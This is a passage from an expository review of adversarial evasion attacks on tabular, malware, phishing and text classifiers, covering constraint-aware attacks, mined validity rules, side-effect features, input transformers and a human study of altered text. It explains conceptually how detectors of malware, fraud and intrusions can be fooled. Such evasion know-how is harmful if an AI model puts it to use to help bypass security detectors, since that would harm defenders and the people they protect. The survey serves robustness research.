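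Strict rules do not necessarily protect a model, since MOEVA reduced the same TabNet model's accuracy to zero with all 360 rules in force. Two other botnet models kept accuracies of 94.0 and 40.8 percent under CAA's normal search, but fell to about zero when MOEVA ran for ten times as many generations. The last two models stayed above 95 percent even then. They may be robust, or a better search may find valid records that they misclassify.

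Penalties can also leave large violations behind. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on Lending Club data by adding up the squared violations of six dependency constraints. The average was 29.9 for plain PGD, which ignores the rules, and 157.8 for CAPGD. However, CAPGD fooled the model more often, and a few badly broken records may account for much of its average because the measure squares each violation. The result still shows why CAA needs its final check.

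CARDIFF alternates PGD with a form of projection. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples, and at each step also moves the record towards satisfying the rules. This reduced the average violation to 1.8, so some records still break a rule. That adjustment requires a gradient, so CARDIFF cannot directly handle if-then rules.

### Rules mined from data

All these attacks need someone to supply the rules. Lending Club required ten dependency constraints, but writing the rules for an unfamiliar dataset could take an expert weeks. Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, CaFA, instead searches the training data for regularities it can express as denial constraints, a kind of rule from database research. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all be true together.

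A lender's data might yield the constraint that a borrower whose mortgage and card debt are both no larger than another borrower's cannot have a larger total. CaFA checks an altered record against this constraint by comparing it with a real record. Suppose the training data contain a borrower with a mortgage of 90,200, a card debt of 4,100 and a total of 94,300. The broken record from the worked example violates the constraint because it has a smaller mortgage (90,000) and a smaller card debt (4,000) but a larger total (95,000). The repaired record, with a total of 94,000, does not violate it.

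The check works here only because the data happens to include a similar borrower. The broken record would pass if it were compared with a borrower who owes 92,000 and 4,500, for a total of 96,500. Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed comparisons only between the same field in two records, to keep the mining fast. Rules of this form can't express the constraint that the total equals the sum of the debts, though many such rules together can approximate it.

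CaFA first alters a record with a version of PGD that keeps each field within its type and range and is designed to change few fields. It then passes the record to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver may change at most half of the fields, and the rest keep the attack's values. CaFA searches for the smallest number of free fields that lets the solver meet the conditions, because each further change might restore the correct label.

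Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of mined rules by two percentages. Completeness is the share of genuine new records that obey every rule. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken records that the mined rules catch. Each broken record violates a handwritten rule. For data on a bank's customers, they compared denial constraints with rules from an older algorithm by Leslie Valiant.

| Mined rules | Number of rules | Genuine records that pass | Broken records caught |
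|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's algorithm does poorly partly because it first groups the values of each continuous field into ranges, four here, so it cannot detect a change within a range. The largest set of denial constraints catches every broken record but also rejects six out of seven genuine ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 constraints as the best balance.

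In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for a different kind of rule, a weighted sum of fields that is about zero in every normal record. For the debts, mortgage + card − total is such a sum, so their method can find the exact equation that CaFA's rules only approximate. The method finds only linear relations, so it would miss a ratio.

The CAPX attack computes a single change and adds it to every record. To handle mismatched units, it gives each rule its own weight, which rises while altered records break that rule. On records it had not seen, CAPX succeeded for 2.9 percent of loans and 75.4 percent of traffic from medical devices. Because it started from normal records, these successes were good loans refused and false alarms. They don't show whether CAPX can get bad loans approved or hide attacks.

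A variant, CAPx, computes a separate change for each record. On Lending Club it succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, against 19.4 percent for a version of MOEVA with a small population. When Nishad and colleagues ran both attacks longer and gave MOEVA a population ten times larger, MOEVA succeeded 69.4 percent of the time and CAPx 56.6 percent, though each MOEVA step took about six times as long.

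### A law of the domain or an accident of the sample

A mined rule may describe something that must be true, such as a total being the sum of its parts, or something that only happened to be true of the people in the data. The mining program cannot distinguish between the two. It can discard a rule when it finds a counterexample, but CaFA allows exceptions in up to 1 percent of the training data because a single typing error would otherwise eliminate a good rule.

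The completeness figures show that many of CaFA's rules are accidental patterns in the data. With the chosen set of 5,000 rules, at least one rule is broken by 11.7 percent of real bank customers, 15.3 percent of census records and 4.6 percent of phishing records. Apart perhaps from a few errors in the data, these records are real, so valid records can break those rules.

Even some of the hand-written rules used as the standard for soundness are doubtful. One of the four rules for the bank data requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and another requires every administrator to have exactly a secondary education. At least 99.8 percent of the bank's records obey each of them, but some students are married and many administrators have degrees. A set of mined rules therefore scores higher on soundness if it rejects married students.

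Looser rules let more attacks count, so a model looks safer than it is when the rules include accidental ones and weaker when rules are missing. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded against the same model about 78 percent of the time under a small set of mined rules and about 30 percent under a set close to the chosen one, and neither percentage is clearly right.

The best way to test whether an altered record is valid is to build the object it describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each one by hand to match its altered record. At best, they succeeded with six (about 55 percent). Enforcing the mined rules did not improve on a version of CaFA that only limited how many fields it changed. The rules included obvious dependencies, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different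 kinds of link. The sample was small, but this was the only test in the study that did not depend on a list of rules.

Nishad and colleagues compared their mined sums for normal and anomalous records. In a water distribution plant, the average was 0.0097 for normal readings and 0.2327 for readings during simulated cyberattacks. The rule may well reflect the physics of the plant, but the data also include the anomalous readings, so a reading that breaks the rule is unusual but possible. For Lending Club loans, both averages were 0.0033, and they did not use the mined rule.

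An altered record passes if its sum is no higher than the average for normal records plus one standard deviation. If the sums followed a bell curve, this limit would reject about 16 percent of normal records. The rule as written also has no lower limit, so it would accept the broken debt record, whose sum is 90,000 + 4,000 − 95,000 = −1,000. The same rule with its signs reversed would give +1,000 and reject the record.

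An expert can often tell whether a rule is a real constraint by asking why a record that breaks it could not exist. The definition of a total rules out an incorrect debt total. Only the lender's choice of products rules out terms other than 36 and 60 months, and that choice could change next year. Nothing rules out a married student. A rule against such records could still be useful as a rough measure of plausibility, because an analyst may examine an unusual record more closely, but it should not decide whether the record is possible.

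Researchers who reuse these tools do not always keep that distinction. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used CaFA to test models on the same bank, census and phishing data. They say CaFA "ensures input validity", but it can ensure at most that an altered record obeys the mined rules.

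## Why a changed feature vector may match no real object

An altered record can obey every listed rule and still match no real object, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found when they tried to rebuild phishing pages by hand. An attacker who finds a feature vector that the model misclassifies still needs an object from which the feature extractor will compute that vector. Researchers call the task of finding such an object the inverse feature-mapping problem. The extractor maps the problem space (the set of real objects) into the feature space (the set of possible feature vectors), and the attacker has to reverse that mapping.

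### What the extractor loses

*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, traces the problem to lossy extraction, meaning that the vector leaves out much of what was in the program. Suppose an extractor computes only a string's length and its share of vowels. For "lfjx", from the domain name lfjx.com that Eykholt and colleagues use as an example, the vector is (4, 0). Every other string of four consonants, such as "bcdf", has the same vector. If y counts as a consonant, 21⁴ = 194,481 strings share it.

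When many strings share a feature vector, the model gives them all the same label. This often helps the attacker, who can use any of them. It can also cause errors that the defender cannot remove by retraining, as when a Twitter bot's statistics match a person's. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) separates these errors from those that retraining could fix.

Many vectors also match no object. A string of four letters has a vowel share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no string has the vector (4, 0.3). Ben-Tov and colleagues give two examples from phishing pages. One feature records whether a page uses the "mailto" function, which opens an email, and an attack might set it to 0.5 although the only possible values are 0 and 1. Another attack might produce a vector in which 100 percent of a page's links are empty and 20 percent lead to other sites, percentages that are possible separately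 but not together.

The extractor is neither injective (different objects can share a vector) nor surjective (some vectors have no object). The difficulty this causes depends on the features. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked PDF detectors that count keywords. An attacker can raise a count by inserting an object that contains the keyword, but removing an object could corrupt the file, so they only allowed counts to increase. They warn that it is much harder to work back to an object from other features, such as n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive symbols, and because the runs overlap, changing one symbol can alter *n* of them.

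Loan records are among the easier cases, because a risk grade encoded as a whole number turns straight back into a grade.

An extractor that cannot be reversed may still be differentiable. Pierazzi and colleagues put image classifiers in this category, because a picture cannot be recovered from the values inside the network but the gradient still shows which pixels to change. Extractors for software are usually neither reversible nor differentiable.

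### Side-effect features

Even when an attacker knows which feature to change, changing it may alter others. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for those that change only because the object must stay valid. To add a call to a system function, for example, an attacker must also supply valid parameters and import the code that the function depends on. The extractor may register each addition as another feature.

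Adding an object to a PDF file makes the file larger, so an attacker who makes no other edit cannot switch on the feature for that object and also reduce the file size (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*). Edits to source code have less predictable effects. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) shows that moving a single variable declaration three lines down changes a series of features.

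If *x* is the original feature vector, *d* the intended change and *n* the side effect, the altered object has the vector *x* + *d* + *n*. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the vowel share of "lfjx" by 0.3 without changing its length. Then *d* = (0, 0.3) and the target is (4, 0.3), which no string can match. Inserting one vowel gives "lfjax", with the vector (5, 0.2), so *n* = (1, −0.1). The extra letter fits the verbal definition of a side effect, but the formula is broader because *n* is the whole difference between the result and the target, including the missing 0.1 of vowel share.

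Whether this ruins the attack depends on the model. For example, a model might compute the score length/2 − 10 × vowel share and flag a string as malicious when the score is positive.

| String | Length, vowel share | Side effect *n* | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lfjx (original) | 4, 0 | – | 2 | yes |
| no such string (target) | 4, 0.3 | 0, 0 | −1 | no |
| lfjax (one vowel inserted) | 5, 0.2 | 1, −0.1 | 0.5 | yes |
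| lajx (one letter replaced) | 4, 0.25 | 0, −0.05 | −0.5 | no |
| lafjax (two vowels inserted) | 6, 0.33 | 2, 0.03 | −0.33 | no |

The target feature vector would fool this model, but inserting one vowel does not, because it also makes the string longer. Replacing a consonant with a vowel has a smaller side effect and does fool the model. If the model treated longer strings as less suspicious, the extra letter would have helped the attacker.

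Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They looked for code fragments containing features typical of harmless apps, but had to discard any fragment that also brought in other features as a side effect and looked malicious overall because of them.

The same edit can also have different effects on different objects. Inserting a vowel raises the vowel share of "lfjx" by 0.2, but that of "google" by only about 0.07 (from 3/6 to 4/7). Pierazzi and colleagues make the same point about adding one piece of code to two programs.

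### The comparison with projection

Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to projection, the step that moves an invalid record to the nearest valid one. The attacker follows the gradient from *x* to *x* + *d*, which lies outside the region that real objects occupy, and then has to make a second move, *n*, back into that region. In their diagram the region consists of two separate areas, so the attacker may end up in a different area from the original object.

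If *d* gives the attacker the best score possible in the permitted feature space, no real object can do better, so the side effects *n* can only weaken the attack or leave it unchanged. If *x* + *d* barely crosses the model's decision boundary, *n* could leave the result on either side, so an attacker who expects side effects has reason to aim well past the boundary.

The last move is usually harder than the comparison suggests. Projecting a debt record requires only the equation total = mortgage + card, but no such equation describes which vectors belong to working programs. So the attacker generally has to build the altered program and run the extractor on it to find *n*.

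### When a real attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems that connect attacks on vectors with attacks on objects. According to the necessary condition, a valid altered object can fool the model only if some permitted change *d* to the original object's vector *x* makes the model misclassify *x* + *d*. The model takes only vectors as input, so if an altered object fools it, that object's vector does too, and subtracting *x* from that vector gives a suitable *d*.

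The proof assumes that the permitted changes include the vector of every valid object. An evaluator can easily break this assumption by setting limits that a real attacker would ignore. Suppose the evaluator of the imaginary model fixes the length at 4 and lets the vowel share change by at most 0.1. Every permitted vector then scores at least 1, so the model flags them all, but it does not flag "lajx". Mined rules that exclude genuine records can cause the same mistake.

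A failed search does not prove that no *d* exists, either: MOEVA fooled botnet models that CAPGD could not.

The sufficient condition is that a successful *d* exists and that, for every permitted change, the attacker knows a valid sequence of transformations that produces that change with no side effects. The attacker can then apply the transformations that produce *d* and obtain an object that the model misclassifies.

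This condition is stricter than a single attack needs, since the attacker only has to produce one successful change. It fails for the imaginary model because no edit produces (4, 0.3), but "lajx" still evades that model. Pierazzi and colleagues require every change to be producible because an attacker may not know which transformations lead to a particular vector.

Their proof also assumes more than the stated condition. It builds the altered object one feature at a time, so the attacker must be able to change any feature by any amount without affecting the rest. This is impossible when a dependency constraint links the fields. For example, a borrower's card debt cannot change while the mortgage and the total debt stay fixed. The stated condition can still hold for such a record if the attacker can change the card debt and the total together.

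An attacker can turn a changed feature vector back into an image almost exactly, because each pixel can be set independently and the only error comes from rounding. Few other objects allow this. Keyword counts in a PDF are hard to lower safely, and adding code to an app to change one feature adds other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues tabulate 11 attacks, including their own, and list these side effects as zero for five, roughly zero for three and not zero for three (one on JavaScript and two on Android apps).

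The five attacks with no side effects include attacks on text, Windows programs, pictures and sound. But an attack can have no side effects even if it doesn't meet the sufficient condition. For example, the Windows attack appends bytes to the end of a file, so the attacker has exact control over the new bytes but no control over the original ones.

A corollary is that an attacker who can produce every permitted change to some of the features can confine the search to those features. For "lfjx", length is such a feature, at least for increases, because inserting consonants makes the string longer and leaves its vowel share at 0. This restriction avoids side effects but may miss successful attacks. The imaginary model rates longer strings as more suspicious, so changing length alone never evades detection, although replacing one letter does.

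### Searching among objects or following a target

In a problem-driven search, the attacker edits real objects and uses the model's responses to choose further edits. Quiring and colleagues used this approach to attack software that identifies who wrote a program from its coding style. Their edits keep a program's behaviour the same, for instance by replacing one kind of loop with another. Monte Carlo tree search tries sequences of these edits and uses the model's scores to select which to extend. The attack reduced the accuracy of two such systems from over 88 percent to 1 percent on programs by 204 authors.

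The attackers needed no gradient and did not have to know which features the systems used. Every score came from an actual program, so it reflected any side effects of the edits. But attackers using this method have to build each candidate and submit it to the model, and without a gradient they learn which edits help only by trying them.

A gradient-driven search uses the model's gradient to choose a direction or target vector, then looks for edits that approximate it. The attacker needs an approximate method for converting vectors back into objects. *PAD* (2023), a study of malware detectors, notes that extracting features from the resulting object does not return the target vector.

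Evidence is mixed on how much this problem weakens attacks. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) describes turning altered vectors into real phishing pages and extracting their features again. The pages fooled the models less often than the altered vectors had. Eykholt and colleagues likewise had less success with domain names when target vectors guided their most thorough search. But in preliminary experiments reported in *PAD*, side effects did not notably weaken attacks on one set of Android features.

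Getting closer to the target vector does not always make an attack more likely to succeed. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that, for network traffic, the best real attack may not resemble the target vector. The same is true of the imaginary model if the attacker may only insert letters. The straight-line distance from (4, 0.3) is about 1.0 for "lfjax" and 2.0 for "lafjax", so a search guided by distance would prefer "lfjax", which fails. Dividing every length by 63, the maximum for this part of a domain name, would reverse the ranking, so the search depends on a choice of units that has nothing to do with the model.

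Mixed strategies use the gradient to guide edits but still check real objects. In one attack on text, the attacker uses the gradient to find the words that most affect the model's output, then replaces them with similar ones. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object at every step of a gradient search so that its vector comes as close as possible to the one the next step would produce. Each new gradient is then computed from a real object's vector. Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit can edit an object toward a target vector and stop early if an intermediate object already fools the model. The gradient narrows the choice of edits, so an attacker can try fewer of them, but computing it requires access to the model or a good imitation of it.

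### What tests on vectors can establish

A proof that no permitted vector fools a model also holds for real objects, as long as the permitted set includes every real object's vector. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) give such a proof in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They use features that the attacker's edits can only raise, such as the number of sections in a program, and a model whose score never falls when a feature rises. No edit can then lower the score, so a file that the model flags stays flagged.

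The guarantee covers only the listed edits and fails for features that measure proportions. Inserting a consonant into a name that contains a vowel lowers the name's proportion of vowels. Similarly, adding text to a program lowers the proportion of every byte value that the new text lacks.

A successful attack on a feature vector is weaker evidence that a model is vulnerable than a successful attack using a real object. The attacker may have no object with that vector, so counting such successes can make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

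Limits on the size of the change can cause the opposite error, making a classifier seem more robust than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a malware detector whose designers had spread its weights evenly so that an attacker would have to change more features. The attack did have to change more features, which made the detector look more robust, but every app that it altered without a software error still fooled the detector. Scano and colleagues' later tests, however, leave some doubt about how many of the altered apps still worked.

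Tong and colleagues tested whether attacks on feature vectors are an adequate substitute for attacks on real files. They trained four PDF detectors to resist altered vectors, then attacked them with software that edits actual files. The two detectors that rely on a file's content and metadata held up well, but the two that rely on its structure did not. The structural detectors improved when the altered vectors used in training left "conserved features" unchanged. Changing one of these features by itself would break the file's malicious function.

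## Transformers for numbers, categories and text

An attacker who edits real objects instead of feature vectors needs a list of possible edits. Eykholt and colleagues provide these edits through input transformers for six types of value: integers, floats (numbers that may have a fractional part), booleans (true or false), strings of text, categories and one-hot categories. They wrote another transformer for executable files.

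### What a transformer contains

In slides for a conference talk, Eykholt and colleagues define a transformer by its actions and its constraints. The actions are elementary edits, such as adding, deleting or substituting a character. The constraints limit these edits. For example, the edited text may have to be alphanumeric and not empty, and the attacker may have only a certain number of edits. The user lists the transformers in a configuration file, one for each field the attacker may change.

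Each transformer changes a single value, so separate dependency functions then update related fields to keep them consistent. One function might recompute a total, and another might rescale a group of features together.

These functions overwrite a field without checking whether its value was correct. If the user also gives the total its own transformer, the dependency function will undo every edit to the total. A mistake in one of these functions will appear in every altered record, and the toolkit will not reject any of them for it.

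### Numbers and booleans

The user decides how far an edit may change a number, in which direction, and whether the result must be a whole number. In one experiment, Eykholt and colleagues let each number change by at most 30 percent of its current value and allowed a length to increase but not decrease.

Under a 30 percent limit, a borrower with a card debt of $5,000 could report anything from $3,500 to $6,500, but a borrower with no card debt could not report any, because 30 percent of zero is zero. If the limit applies to the latest value rather than the original, three successive increases of 30 percent multiply a number by 1.3³, or about 2.2. Rounding can also push a value past the limit. The lowest permitted value for a debt of $4,999 is $3,499.30, which rounds to $3,499.

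A boolean can only be flipped, but the user still has to decide whether both directions make sense. For example, a field that records whether someone has ever defaulted can change from false to true, but not back.

### Categories

An edit to a categorical field replaces its value with another from a closed list. In their mortgage experiment, Eykholt and colleagues made seven fields editable. Four of them (loan limit, loan duration, gender and race) had two possible values each, and the other three had six, seven and eight. An application therefore had 22 possible single edits, few enough to try them all.

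Age, the field with seven values, has a natural order, but a list of categories does not record it. Moving an applicant from the youngest group to the oldest therefore counts as one edit, the same as moving to the next group. A user who wants to prevent large jumps has to write a separate rule.

One-hot categories are easier to break because each edit must change two positions at once. Silva and colleagues reject a one-hot field if any position holds a value other than 0 or 1, if more than one position holds a 1, or if none does. An encoder may validly represent one category with all zeros, but this case cannot be distinguished from an error during an attack, so they treat all such rows as invalid.

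They can also repair a field by setting its highest position to 1 and the rest to 0. Suppose a loan's purpose is medical, encoded as (0,1,0), and a gradient attack that may change each position by up to 0.4 produces (0.4,0.6,0). The repair restores (0,1,0), undoing the attack. Under any limit below 0.5, the original category stays highest. Above 0.5, the category can switch, but the repaired row then differs from the original by 1 in two positions, which is more than the limit allows.

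### Strings

An edit to a string usually adds, deletes or substitutes one character, and even a short string can be edited in many ways. With an alphabet of 26 letters, ten digits and a space, the 13-character string "hospital bill" allows 468 substitutions, 518 insertions and 13 deletions, although a few of these give the same result.

A budget usually limits the attacker's changes. In an example from Eykholt and colleagues, an attacker may edit a string three times and delete at most half of it. A string may also have a part the attacker cannot choose, such as the ending of a domain name. A user-supplied function removes this part before the edit and restores it afterwards.

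The number of characters an edit changes is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. Changing "not late" to "now late" substitutes one character and reverses what a borrower says about their payments. Software can also damage a string by splitting it badly. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe attacks that split a text into pieces, discarded the original and then replaced part of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". Their own software avoids this by keeping the original text.

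### One loan record, three edits

The hypothetical borrower with debts of $90,000 on a mortgage and $5,000 on a card now applies for a loan. The purpose of the loan is medical, and the description reads "L204 hospital bill", where L204 is a reference number that the lender assigned. The tester writes these rules:

- The card debt must be a whole number between 0 and 50,000, within 30 percent of its original value.
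- The purpose must be car, medical or small business.
- The description may contain letters, digits and spaces. The attacker may make up to three single-character edits but cannot change the reference number.
- The mortgage is fixed, and a dependency function sets the total to mortgage plus card debt.

The table shows one edit of each type. The dependency function runs after every edit but makes changes only after the first.

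| Step | Card debt | Purpose | Description | Total debt | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5,000 | medical | L204 hospital bill | 95,000 | – |
| edit the number | 4,000 | medical | L204 hospital bill | 95,000 | whole, in range, 20% lower |
| run the dependency function | 4,000 | medical | L204 hospital bill | 94,000 | total corrected |
| edit the category | 4,000 | car | L204 hospital bill | 94,000 | on the list |
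| edit the text | 4,000 | car | L204 hospital bills | 94,000 | one edit used, reference intact |

The final record passes every check, although it describes a car loan for hospital bills. The tester wrote no rule linking the purpose to the description, so the toolkit doesn't check that they match. The rules would also accept "L204 hospital ball".

### Mixtures and probabilities

Trying every category works when a record has 22 possible edits, but is slow when fields have hundreds of values. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to use gradients on categories. They let a field take values between categories, and either convert these to a real category at the end or use them only for training.

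*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) allows a one-hot field to hold any non-negative fractions that add up to 1, so a loan could be 30 percent car and 70 percent medical. The network converts each category into an embedding, a short list of numbers that it learns in training, and a mixture becomes the weighted average of its categories' embeddings. An earlier method did not require the fractions to add up to 1, so a loan could be fully car and fully medical at once. The newer method did better on both ordinary and attacked records, but it also used a different model of the attacker's costs, which may explain part of the gain.

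In that cost model, each field has a table of prices for changing one category into another. Prices can differ by direction. For example, changing a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, while the reverse costs $10. For one set of card transactions, Kireev and colleagues priced a Yahoo address at $0.12 and an EarthLink address at $50, because EarthLink requires buying internet service. Addresses closed to new users have an infinite price, which the software represents as $10,000. A count of changed fields would miss these differences. The accuracy of the detectors under attack fell steeply as the budget rose towards $1, levelled off, then fell again once the attacker could afford the more expensive addresses.

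Mixtures fit less well with prices. A mixture costs the price of each new category times its share, so an attacker with $3 can buy 30 percent of a $10 change, and one with $100, the largest budget in the study, can buy 1 percent of an impossible change. No fraudster can do either. Kireev and colleagues use mixtures only in training, where speed matters. They measure robustness with a slower search over real categories, which takes 1 to 10 seconds per record.

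*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of category as a probability distribution. A loan might have a 30 percent chance of being a car loan, rather than being 30 percent car. The attack adjusts the probabilities to raise the model's expected loss, then draws complete records from them, so each record contains only real categories.

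The attack must also limit how many fields change, but a count has no gradient. If *p* is the probability that a field keeps its original category, the expected number of changes in that field is 1 − *p*. Xu and colleagues use −ln *p* instead, which is smooth. The two values are close when a change is unlikely (0.10 and 0.11 for *p* = 0.9) but far apart when it is likely (0.9 and 2.3 for *p* = 0.1). Using −ln *p* therefore discourages near-certain changes more than a simple count would. The final draws must still stay within the actual limit on changed fields.

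With two changes allowed, this attack succeeded on 80.5 percent of intrusion records in an average of about 14 seconds. Each record has 20 fields, with 1,103 categories per field. Trying every combination in the most influential fields succeeded on 81.2 percent but took 2,028 seconds, and a greedy search succeeded on 71.3 percent. On gene sequences, where each position has five possible values, trying every combination was often faster.

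Independent draws can separate fields that belong together. Suppose an applicant's employment status and employer type must change together, but the attack gives each an independent 50 percent chance of changing. Half of the draws will change only one of them, producing an unemployed person with an employer or an employed person without one. Xu and colleagues note that independent draws do not require the fields to be independent in the data. The method can still find errors when the fields are dependent, but someone has to discard the contradictory records.

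He and colleagues try to preserve such links by learning them. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the record from it. The attack changes the compressed list. The network then gives each category a probability and puts the most probable one in the altered record, so the record contains only real categories.

On four of six datasets, the autoencoder-based attack produced fewer statistical outliers than ordinary gradient attacks against all three models tested. On census records, for example, the share of outliers against one model fell from 78 to 17 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 96 to 51 percent. He and colleagues measure outliers in the autoencoder's compressed space, which probably favours their method.

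The approach depends on accurate reconstruction. Trained on only 1,000 German credit records, the autoencoder reproduced about 74 percent of categories correctly. Each record has 11 categorical fields, so almost three would be wrong on average before any attack. The attack fooled the models on only 9 to 13 percent of these records, compared with 88 to 100 percent for ordinary gradient attacks.

### How TextAttack divides the work

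Words are also categories, with a very large list of values, but they have synonyms and grammar. Morris and colleagues built their software, TextAttack, specifically for language. It divides an attack into four components:

- The goal function decides whether the model's output counts as a success.
- The transformation generates candidate edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym.
- The constraints reject candidates that, for example, change a word's part of speech or move too far from the original meaning.
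- The search method chooses which candidates to pursue.

In one of their examples, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a phrase praising an actor's performance makes a classifier label it negative.

Eykholt and colleagues put the edits for a data type and the limits on those edits in one transformer. In TextAttack, Morris and colleagues keep them separate, so a researcher can tighten one constraint, change nothing else, and see how many successful attacks no longer work. They rebuilt 16 published attacks this way and found that many shared components. Eykholt and colleagues write that TextAttack does not support custom constraints or dependencies between features. The claim about custom constraints seems too strong, since researchers can add new constraints as components. But a tool that edits text has no obvious place for a rule that links a loan's description to its purpose.

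*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts constraints on text into meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and lack of suspicion. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) illustrates the last kind with a modern academic paper in which one word is replaced by a synonym from Shakespeare's English. The meaning may survive, but a reader would notice the substitution. Software usually relies on approximate checks for these constraints, such as a grammar checker or the distance between sentence embeddings. The 2020 study collected altered texts that broke constraints they were supposed to meet.

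### Whether readers accept altered text

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, who later helped review attacks on tabular models, tested how people react to altered text in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 film and service reviews of at most 50 words each. Nine published attacks had replaced words in the reviews until a classifier mistook positive reviews for negative ones or the reverse.

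Each participant first read five altered and five original texts in random order, without seeing two versions of the same review. They labelled each text, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to identify the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

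Participants gave the expected label to 71.9 percent of altered texts and 88.8 percent of originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise the 28 percent of altered texts that participants labelled differently, but participants also disagreed with the recorded label for 11 percent of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Participants suspected a computer had altered 60.3 percent of the altered texts and 21.4 percent of the originals.

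The results differ sharply by attack. Grouping them by where each attack finds its replacement words, using the descriptions that the two teams give, shows a pattern:

| Source of replacement words | Attacks | Expected label | Suspected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| embeddings adjusted to reflect synonyms | FGA, IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler | 84–88% | 47–64% |
| dictionaries of related words | PWWS, PSO | 64–75% | 66–69% |
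| a language model that fills in a missing word | BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE | 55–71% | 51–64% |
| none (original texts) | – | 89% | 21% |

The four attacks in the first row were the only ones whose labels did not differ significantly from the originals'. A plausible reason is that a language model picks words that fit the gap, even if they change the meaning. For example, "dull" fits "the film was ___" as well as "gripping" does. For BAE and CLARE, readers matched the expected label only 55 percent of the time, when guessing between two labels would give 50 percent. The attacks also differ in their constraints and search methods, which may explain part of the difference.

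A text could keep its label and still be implausible. Participants gave the expected label to 87 percent of texts from the Kuleshov attack but suspected 64 percent of them. Clarity seems to matter a great deal, since participants suspected 87 percent of the altered texts they rated least clear and 26 percent of those they rated clearest. They also suspected texts more often when more words had been changed. This probably helped FGA and IGA, which never changed more than 20 percent of the words, while the other attacks could change up to 40 percent.

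Participants who knew how many words had changed found 52 percent of them. Random guessing would find 20 percent on average in a text with a fifth of its words altered, so readers noticed some of the changes.

The findings on grammar are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors, and that they saw fewer errors when more words had changed. But the researchers asked readers whether a text *respects* the rules of grammar, so swapping "yes" and "no" in the analysis would explain both surprising results. It would also explain why BERT-Attack had the fewest reported errors of the nine attacks when readers saw its texts alone, but the most when they compared them with the originals. The comparison used a differently worded question that avoids this problem. There, readers said that 41 percent of altered texts had new errors,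 while an automatic grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 18 percent.

The study probably overstates how suspicious an ordinary reader would be, because participants read about computer-altered text in its introduction. It also covers only word replacements in short English reviews. Even so, it is direct evidence that text can satisfy an attack's automatic constraints and still make people suspicious.

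### Valid according to the user

Eykholt and colleagues leave the rules to users, which is sensible because no fixed list could cover every type of record. The toolkit's guarantee is only as good as those rules, which can be too loose or too strict. The rules for the hypothetical loan accept a car loan for hospital bills, but forbid paying off a $5,000 card debt in full, which real borrowers do. Both mistakes affect the success rate, and the toolkit cannot detect either. For their mortgage experiment, Eykholt and colleagues chose the seven editable fields based on their understanding of the task. They report the attacks' success rate, number of edits and running time, but no loan officer's judgement of whether the altered applications deserved the original decision.

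Prices have the same weakness. An address that costs $0.12 today may cost more next year, and Kireev and colleagues leave open how a wrong cost model would affect their results.

A tester could check a definition by mixing altered records with genuine ones and showing them to people who know the domain, much as the text study did. A loan officer would probably notice the hospital bills. Eykholt and colleagues published the configuration files for the mortgage experiment, so other researchers can also test how much its results depend on the rules. For example, removing the transformers for age, gender and race would show how many of the reported successes depended on changing those attributes.

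## Combining transformations through search, and what they cost

A single edit is often too small to change a model's output. When a tester allows several edits in a row, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the tester needs a way to choose which to try. Kulynych and colleagues treat this choice as a route-finding problem, so algorithms that find the shortest route on a map can also find the lowest-cost successful attack.

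### The transformation graph

In the transformation graph, each node is an input that the attacker could produce, and each edge is a permitted edit that turns one input into another. Edges point in one direction, so a tester can let an attacker add replies to a Twitter account but not delete them. Each edge has a cost. A series of edits is a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its edges.

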